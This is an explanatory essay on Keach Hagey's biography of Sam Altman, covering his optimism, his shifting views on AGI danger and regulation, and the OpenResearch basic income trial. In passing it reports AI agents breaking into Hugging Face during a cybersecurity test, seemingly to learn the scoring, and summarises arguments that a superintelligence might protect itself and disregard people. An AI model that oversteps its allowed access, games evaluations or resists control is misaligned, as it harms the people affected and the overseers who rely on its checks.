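# Keach Hagey on Sam Altman's beliefs about AGI, abundance and basic income

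## The book and its account of where Altman's optimism came from

Sam Altman, born in 1985, is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Shakeel Hashim's *Book Review* (Transformer, 2025). Altman expects such systems, together with cheap energy, to make most goods and services cheap, a future he calls abundance. They may also eliminate many jobs, which is partly why he has spent years promoting basic income, regular cash paid to people with no work requirement. Before OpenAI he ran Loopt, a location-sharing start-up, and then Y Combinator, an accelerator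 that gives young companies a little money and some months of coaching in return for shares.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote *The Optimist* (2025), which its publisher, W. W. Norton, bills as the first biography of Altman. She drew on more than two hundred interviews. The book covers his life from his childhood in St. Louis to late 2024, a year after OpenAI's board fired him and reinstated him within days.

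### How the book came about

The book grew out of "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader," a profile that Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin published in the Journal in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The main contradiction was that Altman said he feared careless AI releases while his own company was releasing AI quickly.

Altman did not want a biography, and Ian Haworth quotes his reasons in the Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025). Altman objected to "the warping of history" that results when people credit a company or a technological revolution to a single person, and he thought a book about him was "a decade or two premature". He eventually sat for interviews. Hagey told TechCrunch that she did not share his worries, because her subject was a person and not an organisation, and because OpenAI had presented itself from the start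 as a moral project, which made it fair to ask about the moral formation of the man in charge.

Haworth agrees with Altman about the timing, and suspects the book of cashing in on a fashionable name. The complaint is a bit unfair to the reporting, which Haworth himself calls excellent, but it has some merit when it comes to Altman's beliefs. Most of them are forecasts, and Hagey's story ends too early to test any of the large ones (AGI, very cheap energy, an economy that no longer needs most people's labour). A biographer writing at that point can say where a forecast came from and what Altman did about it, but not yet whether he was right.

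### A promoter, and a worldview

The Kirkus review of *The Optimist* sums up Hagey's portrait of Altman as that of a promoter and an evangelist. She does not present him as an inventor or much of an engineer. The review cites two remarks by people around him. One is that you could leave him on an island of cannibals and come back later to find him king. The other is from the investor Peter Thiel, who told Hagey that "we should treat him as more of a messiah figure". Andrew Keen, who interviewed Hagey on his podcast Keen On America, suggested that she could just as well have called the book *The Salesman*. She said Altman had an exceptional gift for getting investors and talented engineers to share a vision, and thought OpenAI could not have succeeded without it.

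Her second claim is that the ideas he promotes belong together. Kirkus quotes her on "Altman's many pet projects and obsessions" (AI, universal basic income, affordable housing and techno-utopianism) that "cohered into a worldview". Kirkus applies the phrase to one venture among several and never names that venture. The elements closely resemble those of Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which proposed taxing companies and land and paying out the proceeds, but the connection is a guess. Since "cohered" implies that the interests were once separate, the phrase supports the view that Altman fitted them together at some point, but not the stronger view that he was carrying out a plan all along.

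The optimism of the title is techno-optimism, the belief that technological progress is the main way to improve human life and should go faster. People with very different views use the label, so it reveals little about Altman's own. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a techno-optimist manifesto that opened with the words "We are being lied to". Fortune (2023) counted Altman among the Silicon Valley figures who were then rushing to defend optimism about technology, and criticized Andreessen's version for leaving no room for doubt. The same article quoted Gary Marcus, one of the most persistent critics of the AI industry, calling himself a techno-optimist too. Hagey traces the particulars of Altman's optimism to his family, his generation and two older men.

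### Where the optimism came from

Hagey gives a good deal of weight to the work of Altman's father, Jerry, who worked on financing affordable housing through deals between government and private investors. In a typical deal of this kind, a public body provides tax credits, cheap loans or land, private investors supply the rest of the money, and the owners keep rents low in return. Sam Altman grew up with an example of someone treating a social problem as a matter of deal-making, in which government and profit-seeking investors could work toward the same goal if somebody structured the terms well.

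Hagey also points to the social progress that Altman saw in his own lifetime. He is gay, he grew up in the Midwest of the 1990s, and he was thirty when the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. Someone with that history has a personal reason to expect that things get better. (It is a reason to expect *social* improvement, which came through courts, campaigns and changed minds. It says less about what a new machine will do.)

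Another source of Altman's optimism was Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, who backed Loopt when Altman was still a student at Stanford and kept advising him to think bigger. This advice suits a start-up investor. Most companies in a portfolio fail, but a failed one can lose no more than the stake, and one enormous success can pay for all the rest, so the costly mistake is to pass on that success. Altman has extended this reasoning to life in general. In early 2019, on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that pessimism was the most expensive mistake an investor could make, and probably "the most common mistake to make in life". He also said that a bigger technological wave than any before was certain "unless the world gets destroyed" very soon.

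The argument is weakest when it moves from investing to life. Optimism is profitable for a venture investor because the possible losses are limited. Altman's own exception concerns an unlimited loss, which isn't a remote possibility for a man building AGI, a technology he has himself described as a possible danger to everyone. Cowen raised a narrower objection in the conversation, asking why he could not be an optimist in general and still doubt that venture capitalists would do well.

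Thiel's influence is the most specific of the four, and the one with the clearest effect on what Altman did. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, holds that progress outside software has slowed since the middle of the twentieth century. Computers kept improving, while energy, transport and much of medicine did not change nearly as much as people around 1960 had expected. His venture firm put the complaint into a slogan in 2011: we wanted flying cars, and got 140 characters. (Cowen had made a related case the same year in *The Great Stagnation*.)

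This thesis is gloomy only about the recent past, so it leaves room for optimism about the future. If progress slowed because investors and regulators lost their nerve, and not because the easy discoveries had run out, then the missing technologies can still be built, and an investor who looks for them will find little competition. But more money and daring will achieve less than Thiel's followers hope if the real trouble is that new ideas are getting harder to find.

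Altman took the hopeful reading. When he became president of Y Combinator in 2014, the accelerator was best known for websites and apps. He turned it towards hard tech, start-ups built on difficult science or engineering. That year he publicly asked founders to apply with companies in energy, biotechnology, robotics and AI, and two nuclear companies, Helion and Oklo, joined the programme. In her account of Thiel as a mentor, part of which WIRED ran as an excerpt, Hagey presents this shift as a fairly direct application of the stagnation thesis.

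Hagey's own reporting complicates this account. As Hashim retells it in Transformer, Altman made a list at the start of college of what he wanted to work on, with AI, nuclear energy and education at the top, in that order. That would have been about 2003, years before Thiel's slogan. Altman also told Hagey that as a child he already thought computers would one day learn to think. If both stories are accurate, Thiel did not give Altman his subjects, but he could have explained why other people had neglected them and so given him a reason to invest in them.

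The stories may not be fully reliable. Hashim puts "supposedly" before the list, and the childhood memory is one Altman recalled as a middle-aged executive, of a thought that suits his job. Olle Haggstrom (2025), in his disappointed review *On Sam Altman*, found the treatment of Altman's childhood and adolescence very cursory. That matters most for the claim about his father, which depends on those years more than any other part of the explanation does. The claim is plausible, but it rests on a resemblance between the father, who made public-private deals for housing, and the son, who likes such deals.

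### Government as a partner

Altman is friends with Thiel, a libertarian who backed Donald Trump in 2016, but Hagey described Altman's own politics to TechCrunch as "pretty traditionally progressive". Much of what he has supported is ordinary centre-left policy in a technological setting, such as more housing, cash for people who lose out, and public money for science. Hagey looks to his upbringing to explain his politics too. The Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, mentions with some scorn her passage on the progressive rabbi of the family's synagogue and on *tikkun olam*, the Jewish idea of repairing the world.

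The practical side of this is Altman's long-held view that government should fund and guide AI research. In a March 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, he asked governments to monitor and regulate the development of superhuman AI, and to give generous research funding to groups that followed the safety rules. This sets him apart from Andreessen, who argues in his manifesto that most attempts to slow AI down are morally wrong. It also fits his father's model rather well, in which the state sets terms and puts in money.

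Hagey's reporting on Loopt suggests a less idealistic reading. Loopt tracked people's phones, and the privacy dangers were obvious. By her account, Altman talked about them with relish and used them to present his company as the careful one. He took this message to Washington. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Hagey writes that the idea was to suggest to lawmakers "that they could regulate the industry now", with Loopt as a helpful partner in writing the rules. Hashim rightly finds the likeness to OpenAI's later lobbying striking. A founder can sincerely want regulation and also see that asking for it first is a way to help write it.

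Despite his progressive politics, Altman stood beside Trump, a Republican president, at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a data-centre project with a headline price of $500 billion. Hagey attributed this to temperament, telling TechCrunch that both men are deal-makers and that Trump respects a big deal with a big price. Stargate's money was private, though, and the government's role was closer to endorsement than to the funding and guidance Altman had asked for ten years earlier.

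### Whether he means it

The discussion so far takes Altman's stated beliefs largely at face value, which readers may reasonably question. Hagey's general answer is that Altman is a salesman, and that it is normal for what a salesman says to differ from what then happens. A founder has to pitch investors on a company that doesn't exist yet. Some of what he says will turn out to be false, and people in the business don't consider that lying.

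This is a fair defence of forecasts, but it does not cover statements about the present, which much of Hagey's own evidence concerns. Senior managers at Loopt complained to the board that Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true". At OpenAI he personally owned the company's start-up fund while saying in public that he had no equity in OpenAI, which Keen On America lists among the main reasons for the board's distrust. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told a director that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine them. A Y Combinator partner gave Hagey a kinder explanation, that Altman tries to do the right thing but avoids conflict and sometimes moves so fast "that he breaks trust".

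Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which came out at the same time as Hagey's book, is harsher on Altman. In a passage that Hashim quotes, Hao writes that Altman misled people so habitually that he at times said things "he didn't even seem to believe himself". Hashim reports that Hao's book corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's. He thinks Hao's reporting is exemplary but her arguments about AI are flimsy. He prefers Hagey's book, though he faults it for sometimes being too quick to give Altman the last word.

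Other reviewers had trouble understanding Altman. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* notes that he mostly equivocated when Hagey asked how turning OpenAI into a for-profit company was consistent with its founding wish to avoid an AI arms race. Haggstrom found him opaque and was unsure whether to blame Altman or the book.

The case against him has grown since. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), which opens with secret memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to three board members in the fall of 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had compiled similar material, and quotes the reporters' summary of the material as "an accumulation of alleged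 deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found competing companies, so their accounts call for some caution, though Sutskever wrote his memos while he was still at OpenAI.

Gary Marcus extends the charge to the visions themselves. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (2026), he observes that Altman often changes the subject with hype when he is in trouble, and suspects that OpenAI's policy paper of that week, a sort of New Deal for the age of superintelligence, was an example. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because OpenAI is in some kind of trouble most weeks and any grand paper it published would coincide with bad news.

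Altman's hopeful and alarming statements have both been useful to him, so the usual test for an interested witness, believing what he says against his own interest, works badly here. His hopeful statements attract investors. His alarming ones have helped too. Tim Wu, in a review that Hagey's publisher excerpts, credits her with showing how Altman turned Elon Musk's "paranoia into enormous sums of money" for OpenAI. At Loopt, the privacy fears were part of the pitch.

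Dates and money are better evidence. If Altman really put AI and nuclear energy on a list in 2003, he did so when he wasn't raising funds for either. He has also put a lot of his own money into some of these ideas, which people seldom do for a talking point. But investing in a reactor company shows only that he thinks reactors may be profitable, not that he believes their electricity will free anyone from work.

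## What Altman has believed about AGI and its dangers since 2014

In February 2014 Altman published a short blog post with the title "AI". DeepMind, a London laboratory that openly aimed at AGI, had recently taught a program to play Atari games, and Google had just bought the company. Altman talked this over with Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, and then wrote that AI might become the most important technological development of all. (This is Hagey's account as an unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, relates it.)

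At this point Altman was more curious than frightened. He set chess programs aside because they "just search a gigantic solution space very quickly", and he wondered whether people would even want conscious machines. The best outcome he could imagine was for computers to excel at doing things and people to become "really good at thinking". That division of labour depended on computers never becoming creative.

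He made much the same point at a Wall Street Journal conference that year. At the same conference in October 2023, he said, "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought", and Fortune (2023) pointed out that he had been one of those people. His 2014 post did include an "if", though, and within a year he had stopped relying on it.

### Fear, and a plan for regulation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Hagey treats the book as a major influence on Altman. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper before any of them has worked out how to tame one. Much of the book's thinking came from an older circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who at first assumed that a superintelligence would automatically be good. He came to believe that it would probably kill everyone unless its builders first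 solved alignment, the problem of giving it goals compatible with human ones. Thiel paid for much of this work, funding Yudkowsky's institute and helping build up its conference, through which DeepMind's founders reached him. Hagey's prologue describes a dinner in November 2023 at which Thiel, despite his early support for these ideas, warned Altman that apocalyptic thinking had spread too far inside OpenAI.

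Altman set out his own view of the danger in two blog posts in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence, his term for superintelligence, "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely, but unlikely to kill everyone.

Altman argued, mostly restating Bostrom's case in plainer words, that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being evil. Most goals a program might pursue could make use of resources that people are currently using. Staying in existence also helps with most goals, so a program may come to protect itself even if nobody asked it to. A superintelligence might remove people the way people wash bacteria off their hands, without hatred. Altman added that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted, which he had learned as a student in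 Stanford's AI lab.

Altman said it was hard to have strong opinions about whether such machines were "ten or one hundred years away". He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly speed up, or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. He had also changed his mind about creativity. Human intelligence, he now thought, might be nothing more than "a small number of algorithms operating with a lot of compute power", in which case no natural barrier would stop machines from doing the thinking that his 2014 bargain had left to people.

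In the second post, reproduced in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman described the regulation he was asking governments for. A new agency would look for groups training such a system, and companies would periodically show it what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, get a human's approval before each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. He was "not very optimistic" that this would stop anything but accidents. The first superintelligence would have to operate under rules that forbade it to harm humanity or to affect the world at all, except to detect others like it. Altman admitted nobody knew how to build in such rules.

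Altman also thought American companies had such a large head start that they would keep their lead under a little regulation, despite the usual objection that regulation at home would let another country get ahead. He wrote that the good outcome, in which superintelligence solves humanity's serious problems, was in his opinion "not the default case".

One reader of the reposted essays considers them an honest record of what Altman believed, because he wrote them before he had money or reputation at stake in AGI. That is mostly right, though he acquired that stake only a few months later.

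### The case for building it first

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it. It is only a few sentences long, and its reasoning goes like this:

1. Can anyone stop humanity from developing AI? "Almost definitely not."
2. If it is going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.
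3. So perhaps Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn start-up money if it worked.

Altman promised to comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation". OpenAI launched that December.

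This argument is incomplete even if AI is unstoppable, which is the claim most of its critics attack. If AI is unstoppable, somebody will build AGI eventually, but that could take ten years or fifty, and Altman had written in his second post that making it safe would need a huge amount of research that had hardly begun. To justify starting now, he has to assume that whoever comes first will have a lasting influence on what follows, as he had said in the spring. He also has to assume that one more well-funded laboratory improves the odds of a good winner by more than it shortens the time for safety work. The whole case depends on that comparison, but Altman doesn't make it in the email, or give any reason to think Google is the wrong owner.

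In June Altman also suggested to Musk that they delay a planned public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and then release it as the thoughts of people already doing the work. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* also includes this exchange, with Musk's reply, "Agree on all". Altman expected the delay to win the letter more support, and he may have been right, but it also meant that the competing laboratory would exist before any constraints were in place.

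The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best early criticism within days of OpenAI's launch. An interviewer had asked Altman whether giving powerful AI to everyone would also give it to Dr. Evil. Altman answered that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor, much as decent people collectively contain criminals now. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander objected that both sides were discussing who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". If the machines may not obey anyone, as Altman had argued in February, having many of them does not obviously help. If laboratories publish everything, the careful ones cannot stop to check their work without the careless ones catching up.

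Hagey reports that Altman had absorbed an earlier essay by Alexander, "Meditations on Moloch". It is about a trap in which each competitor acts sensibly and all of them end up worse off, and Alexander saw a well-aligned superintelligence as a possible way out. Altman's email is a fairly clear example of the trap, because any founder can say that AGI is coming anyway and that he had better be the one to build it, and each founder who acts on this makes AGI come sooner. Musk, Amodei and Sutskever have since started their own AI companies, each with some version of the belief that OpenAI was the wrong place to build AGI.

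The founders had turned the argument on one another much earlier. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared one under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and that the company structure then under discussion could produce one under Musk. They had questions for Altman as well: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" Altman's reply, the next day, was that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. (He later spent years replacing it.)

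Being first could also be a commercial tactic. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Simon Willison quotes from the court record, Altman proposed releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers before a rival did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". One could see this as slowing the race by staying ahead, but any company with a lead would also like to discourage competitors.

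None of this proves that OpenAI made the world more dangerous. Google was well ahead in 2015, it is reasonable to fear a monopoly on AGI, and if OpenAI had never existed somebody else might have built large language models only a year or two later. But the claim that nobody can stop AI became truer, partly because OpenAI did more than most to draw new groups into building it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever defended that claim in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023, with reasons that the email had lacked. They argued that the benefits were enormous, that the cost of building superintelligence fell every year, and that the number of groups building it was growing fast. Stopping it, they wrote, "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

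### Gradual change as a safety measure

By 2023 Altman had a better answer to the charge of racing. He argued that people adapt to a dangerous technology most safely when it reaches them in steps. He described this adaptation to Hagey when she visited OpenAI during the first excitement over ChatGPT. *Taking the AGI pill* quotes him as saying that much of the world was going through what his staff had gone through earlier, "really grappling with this", and that it was both exciting and terrifying. He said OpenAI would "try to be a voice of some guidance along the way".

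He went further in an interview around the same time and said that short timelines were safer than long ones. This puzzled a reader of *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Another reader suggested that the head of an AI company has to believe something of the kind, much as one might persuade oneself that nuclear proliferation makes the world safer. OpenAI gave an argument for the view in a February 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. If AGI arrives early, there are fewer spare chips for it to run on, so its abilities grow at a rate people can follow. After decades more of chip-making, someone may find the missing algorithm and immediately run it at enormous scale. An early start may also mean fewer competitors to coordinate.

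This argument is a serious response to the fear that AI progress will suddenly accelerate, but it works only while chips are scarce. Within about a year, Altman was trying to raise money to build chip plants and data centres on a scale that startled people in the industry. Building them would remove the scarcity that the argument relies on for safety.

Altman was still warning about extinction in May 2023, when he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The board fired him that November mainly because it distrusted him, and by Hagey's account AI safety was not the central issue. Altman had earlier described the board's power to fire him as an important safeguard, but after his return he began replacing the structure that gave it that power. He seems to have decided that a control strong enough to halt OpenAI threatened the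 mission.

### From threat to abundance

In September 2024 Altman published "The Intelligence Age", the essay that Hagey uses in her epilogue. He wrote that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, had worked. It "got predictably better with scale", meaning with bigger networks, more data and more computing power, and people put more and more resources into it. His 2015 guess about a few algorithms and a lot of compute had turned out well. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap* reports that he now thought superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Three thousand days from then runs to late 2032, and five thousand to 2038.

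In 2015 Altman saw the danger in somebody building AGI, but in this essay he warned that the world might not produce enough chips and electricity to run AI. If it doesn't, he argued, AI will become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* also quotes his concession that this "will not be an entirely positive story" and notes that he expected some people to lose their jobs.

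The warning makes reasonable economic sense, because when demand exceeds supply, the people with the most money get what is available. But more supply lowers the price without determining who owns the machines or sets their rules. A company that needs many data centres also has an obvious reason to describe a shortage of them as an injustice.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The final clause qualifies the claim, but TIME reported that the company was already turning its attention to superintelligence.

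"Three Observations", from February 2025, is the closest Altman has come to putting his optimism in mathematical form. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. Taken literally, with logarithms to base ten, this means each new level takes ten times the resources of the last, which by itself seems like a reason to stop. His second observation is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. That helps customers more than the company trying to reach the next level. The third is that the economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. If that holds, each new level eventually repays its cost many times over, and Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The first two observations roughly summarize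 things people had measured, but the third, on which his conclusion depends, is a forecast about the economy.

Altman was less optimistic in the essay about who would benefit. He thought that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average, but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI*, 2025). He suggested the "strange-sounding" idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI.

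He followed it in June with "The Gentle Singularity". The singularity is an old name for the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. Altman claimed that it had begun and felt surprisingly normal. "The takeoff has started," he wrote. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Superintelligence Predictions*, highlights his statements that humanity was "close" to superintelligence, that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and that robots would take over building AI's infrastructure. Altman still put solving alignment first, followed by making superintelligence cheap and preventing any one person, company or country from controlling it.

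| | 2015 posts | 2024 and 2025 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Extinction a real prospect; the good case "not the default" | Great prosperity, with painful disruption |
| Main worry | A machine that removes people while pursuing another goal | Scarce or concentrated AI; alignment as a task to complete |
| Timing | Probably decades away | "A few thousand days", then "close" |
| Speed | Possibly sudden | Fast but smooth |
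| Policy | A new agency, inspections, limits on self-improvement | Few specific rules; wider access |

Oddly, Altman expressed less alarm about superintelligence as he moved its expected arrival closer. Someone who thought in 2015 that it was deadly and decades off should, other things equal, be more worried when they think it is nearly here. Altman could have good reasons to be less worried. Systems trained on human writing turned out to understand instructions far better than the single-minded optimisers Bostrom had in mind, and several years of public use had passed without a catastrophe. But Altman doesn't return to his 2015 argument in any of the three essays to explain which step was wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from running the company.

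### Doom, utopia and 2026

Altman's language has been even bolder in 2026. In the spring he told an interviewer that the world seemed to be somewhere in the takeoff, and in July Fortune published *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). The rest of that headline was about an incident nobody had predicted, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

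OpenAI has become impatient with people who stress such dangers. In April, after violence directed at Altman, its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the SF Standard that part of the public debate was "not necessarily responsible". *Eat Your Words* (2026) says he put the blame squarely on "doomers", and criticises Silicon Valley for speaking in extremes and then asking everyone to calm down. The comment was Lehane's, not Altman's, and Altman's own warnings in 2015 were at least as stark as those of most doomers.

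Then in September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Altman had thanked Amodei above all others for reading drafts of the 2015 posts, and the call fits those posts better than it fits the email to Musk. If the leading laboratories can agree to slow down, the race was not as unstoppable as the founding argument assumed. However, supporting a collective slowdown commits Altman to little, because OpenAI would give up nothing unless its rivals did the same.

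Hagey explains these swings by placing predictions of doom and utopia in a single "hype universe", since both assume that AI will be almost unimaginably powerful and make the people building it the most important people alive. Her best evidence is from June 2015, when Altman told a conference audience that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that some great companies would come along first. Altman, who had just invested in a company that did AI safety research, also said President Obama should commit perhaps $100 billion to such research. Galef (2015) quotes both remarks in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.

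The view explains how Altman can easily promote stories of both doom and utopia, but it is a weaker reason to disbelieve them. Both stories share a premise about what AI will be able to do, and one can check that premise separately from what happens next. Hagey told TechCrunch in 2025 that she had become less sceptical of AI's economic power, and later events have supported that change of mind. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in mathematical analysis open since 1991, and a computer checked the proof. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, though Decrypt reported that month that, by the lab's own count, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

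"Hype" is now a poor word for the claim that the machines would become very capable. It may still fit the confident predictions about how they will affect everyone else, since the proofs and the code don't show whether those predictions are right. Altman did at least date some of his forecasts in "The Gentle Singularity". He expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and they did. He expected robots that can do real work in the physical world in 2027.

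## Basic income and the plan to tax companies and land, from 2016

If machines do most of the work, people who live on wages will need another way to get a share of what the machines produce. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Altman announced that Y Combinator's new nonprofit laboratory, YC Research, would pay for a study of basic income. He expected technology to keep removing traditional jobs while creating enormous wealth, and he thought some national form of basic income would follow. According to Recall's *In conversation with Sam Altman*, a summary of a 2024 interview, he also wanted to improve the existing safety net and believed that people could make good decisions if someone simply gave them money.

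Hagey discusses the study alongside Altman's interest in housing and his brief interest in running for office. YC Research also started a project on building new cities with cheaper homes. In 2017 Altman considered running for governor of California, and that July he published a platform called the United Slate, which had cheaper housing among its main aims. He hoped to recruit candidates for the 2018 elections. He didn't run, and little came of the slate, but the episode helps explain why Sutskever and Brockman were asking him about his political goals that September.

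Housing also matters to basic income because landlords in a city that builds few homes can raise rents when tenants have more cash, and so collect some of the basic income themselves. Altman's later plan included a tax on land.

### The OpenResearch study

YC Research became OpenResearch, and payments in the main study began in November 2020. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) describes the study's design. Two nonprofits recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in ten Texas counties, including the Dallas area, and nine Illinois counties, including the Chicago area. Their household incomes could not exceed three times the federal poverty level and averaged about $29,900.

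All 3,000 participants started on $50 a month. The researchers then picked 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. The $50 probably helped to keep them answering surveys, and 96 per cent still did so near the end. Nobody had to do anything for the money. Illinois passed a law so that people would not lose their food stamps or Medicaid because of the payments.

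The research papers list federal grants and private donors as sources of funding. Altman reportedly gave $14 million, about a third of the cost of the payments alone, which came to $36 million for the people who received $1,000 a month and $3.6 million for the control group.

The people who got $1,000 worked somewhat less than the control group. The 95 per cent ranges below are approximate and are calculated from Vivalt and colleagues' standard errors.

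| Outcome | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share employed | 4.1 points lower | 0.8 to 7.4 points lower |
| Participant's weekly hours | 1.3 fewer | 0.1 to 2.5 fewer |
| Weekly hours, participant and partner together | 2.5 fewer | 1.0 to 4.0 fewer |
| Participant's wages per year | $1,600 lower | $3,400 lower to $200 higher |
| Measured spending per month | $284 higher | $188 to $380 higher |

The researchers put the loss of income from wages and other sources at about $1,800 a year per participant, roughly 5 per cent. They combined several estimates to get that figure and give no standard error for it, so it is less certain than the fall in employment.

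The estimated fall in employment has also grown. In the first version, from July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues reported a fall of 2.0 points and an income loss of $1,500. The revised estimate combines surveys, which alone show a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' reports to the state, which alone show a fall of 6.6 points. The state records miss some gig work, but the researchers found no sign that people had moved into it.

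Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. The cushion fairly clearly did not help them hold out for better jobs, as had been hoped, since the study can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but did not start significantly more businesses. People in their twenties may have studied a little more, but that could easily be chance.

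Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that recipients spent at least $300 more a month, especially on housing, food and cars. Their savings rose modestly, but so did their debts, and the effect on net worth was close to zero. In an earlier draft, Bartik and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than $5,700. Of each extra dollar, about 30 cents went to spending and 28 cents made up for lower household earnings, according to surveys, and 44 cents are unaccounted for. The researchers suspect that most of this was spending people forgot to report.

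*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security that soon faded. Recipients used more hospital, emergency and dental care, but neither their own reports nor blood tests showed better physical health. The January 2026 version rules out even a very small gain, of more than 0.02 standard deviations, on the overall index. It can't show much about deaths, because few thirty-year-olds die within three years. General well-being also rose in the first year and then fell back, so a one-year trial would have looked like a success.

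These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped cash would lead to better careers or health, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing them, given who helped to fund the work. Vivalt and colleagues make the fair point that people with more money chose more time off, which suggests they value it highly, and that a policymaker might count this as a benefit.

Results from other American trials look more favourable to basic income. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, reports large increases in full-time work in nearly 60 per cent of programmes. But some of the memo's evidence comes from studies without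 random assignment, and simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. In the OpenResearch data, about 58 per cent of the people on $1,000 had jobs at the start and roughly 72 per cent did during the payments, but employment in the control group also rose, from 59 to 74 per cent, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

### What three years of payments cannot test

The study is much more relevant to Altman's second reason for basic income, the better safety net, than to his first, because it gave money temporarily to a few low-income people in an economy full of jobs.

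The payments were temporary, and someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason not to abandon a career, so a permanent income might reduce work by more. Recipients searched harder for jobs in the final year of payments, and after the payments ended the gap in employment shrank and was no longer statistically significant. But under standard economic theory they should have saved about 90 per cent of a windfall like this, and they saved almost none, so they spent rather as though the income would last. The researchers kept surveying participants online until early 2026, and *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"* describes how they will test whether any effects outlast the money.

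The study was also too small to affect rents, wages or prices, because its thousand recipients were spread over nineteen counties. A payment to every adult could affect all three. Nobody in the study paid a tax to fund the payments, either. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by economists who have evaluated trials in Germany and Austria, notes that if progressive income taxes fund a basic income, only people with low market incomes gain overall. Everyone else gets the payment and a larger tax bill, and a trial that only hands out money cannot show how they would respond.

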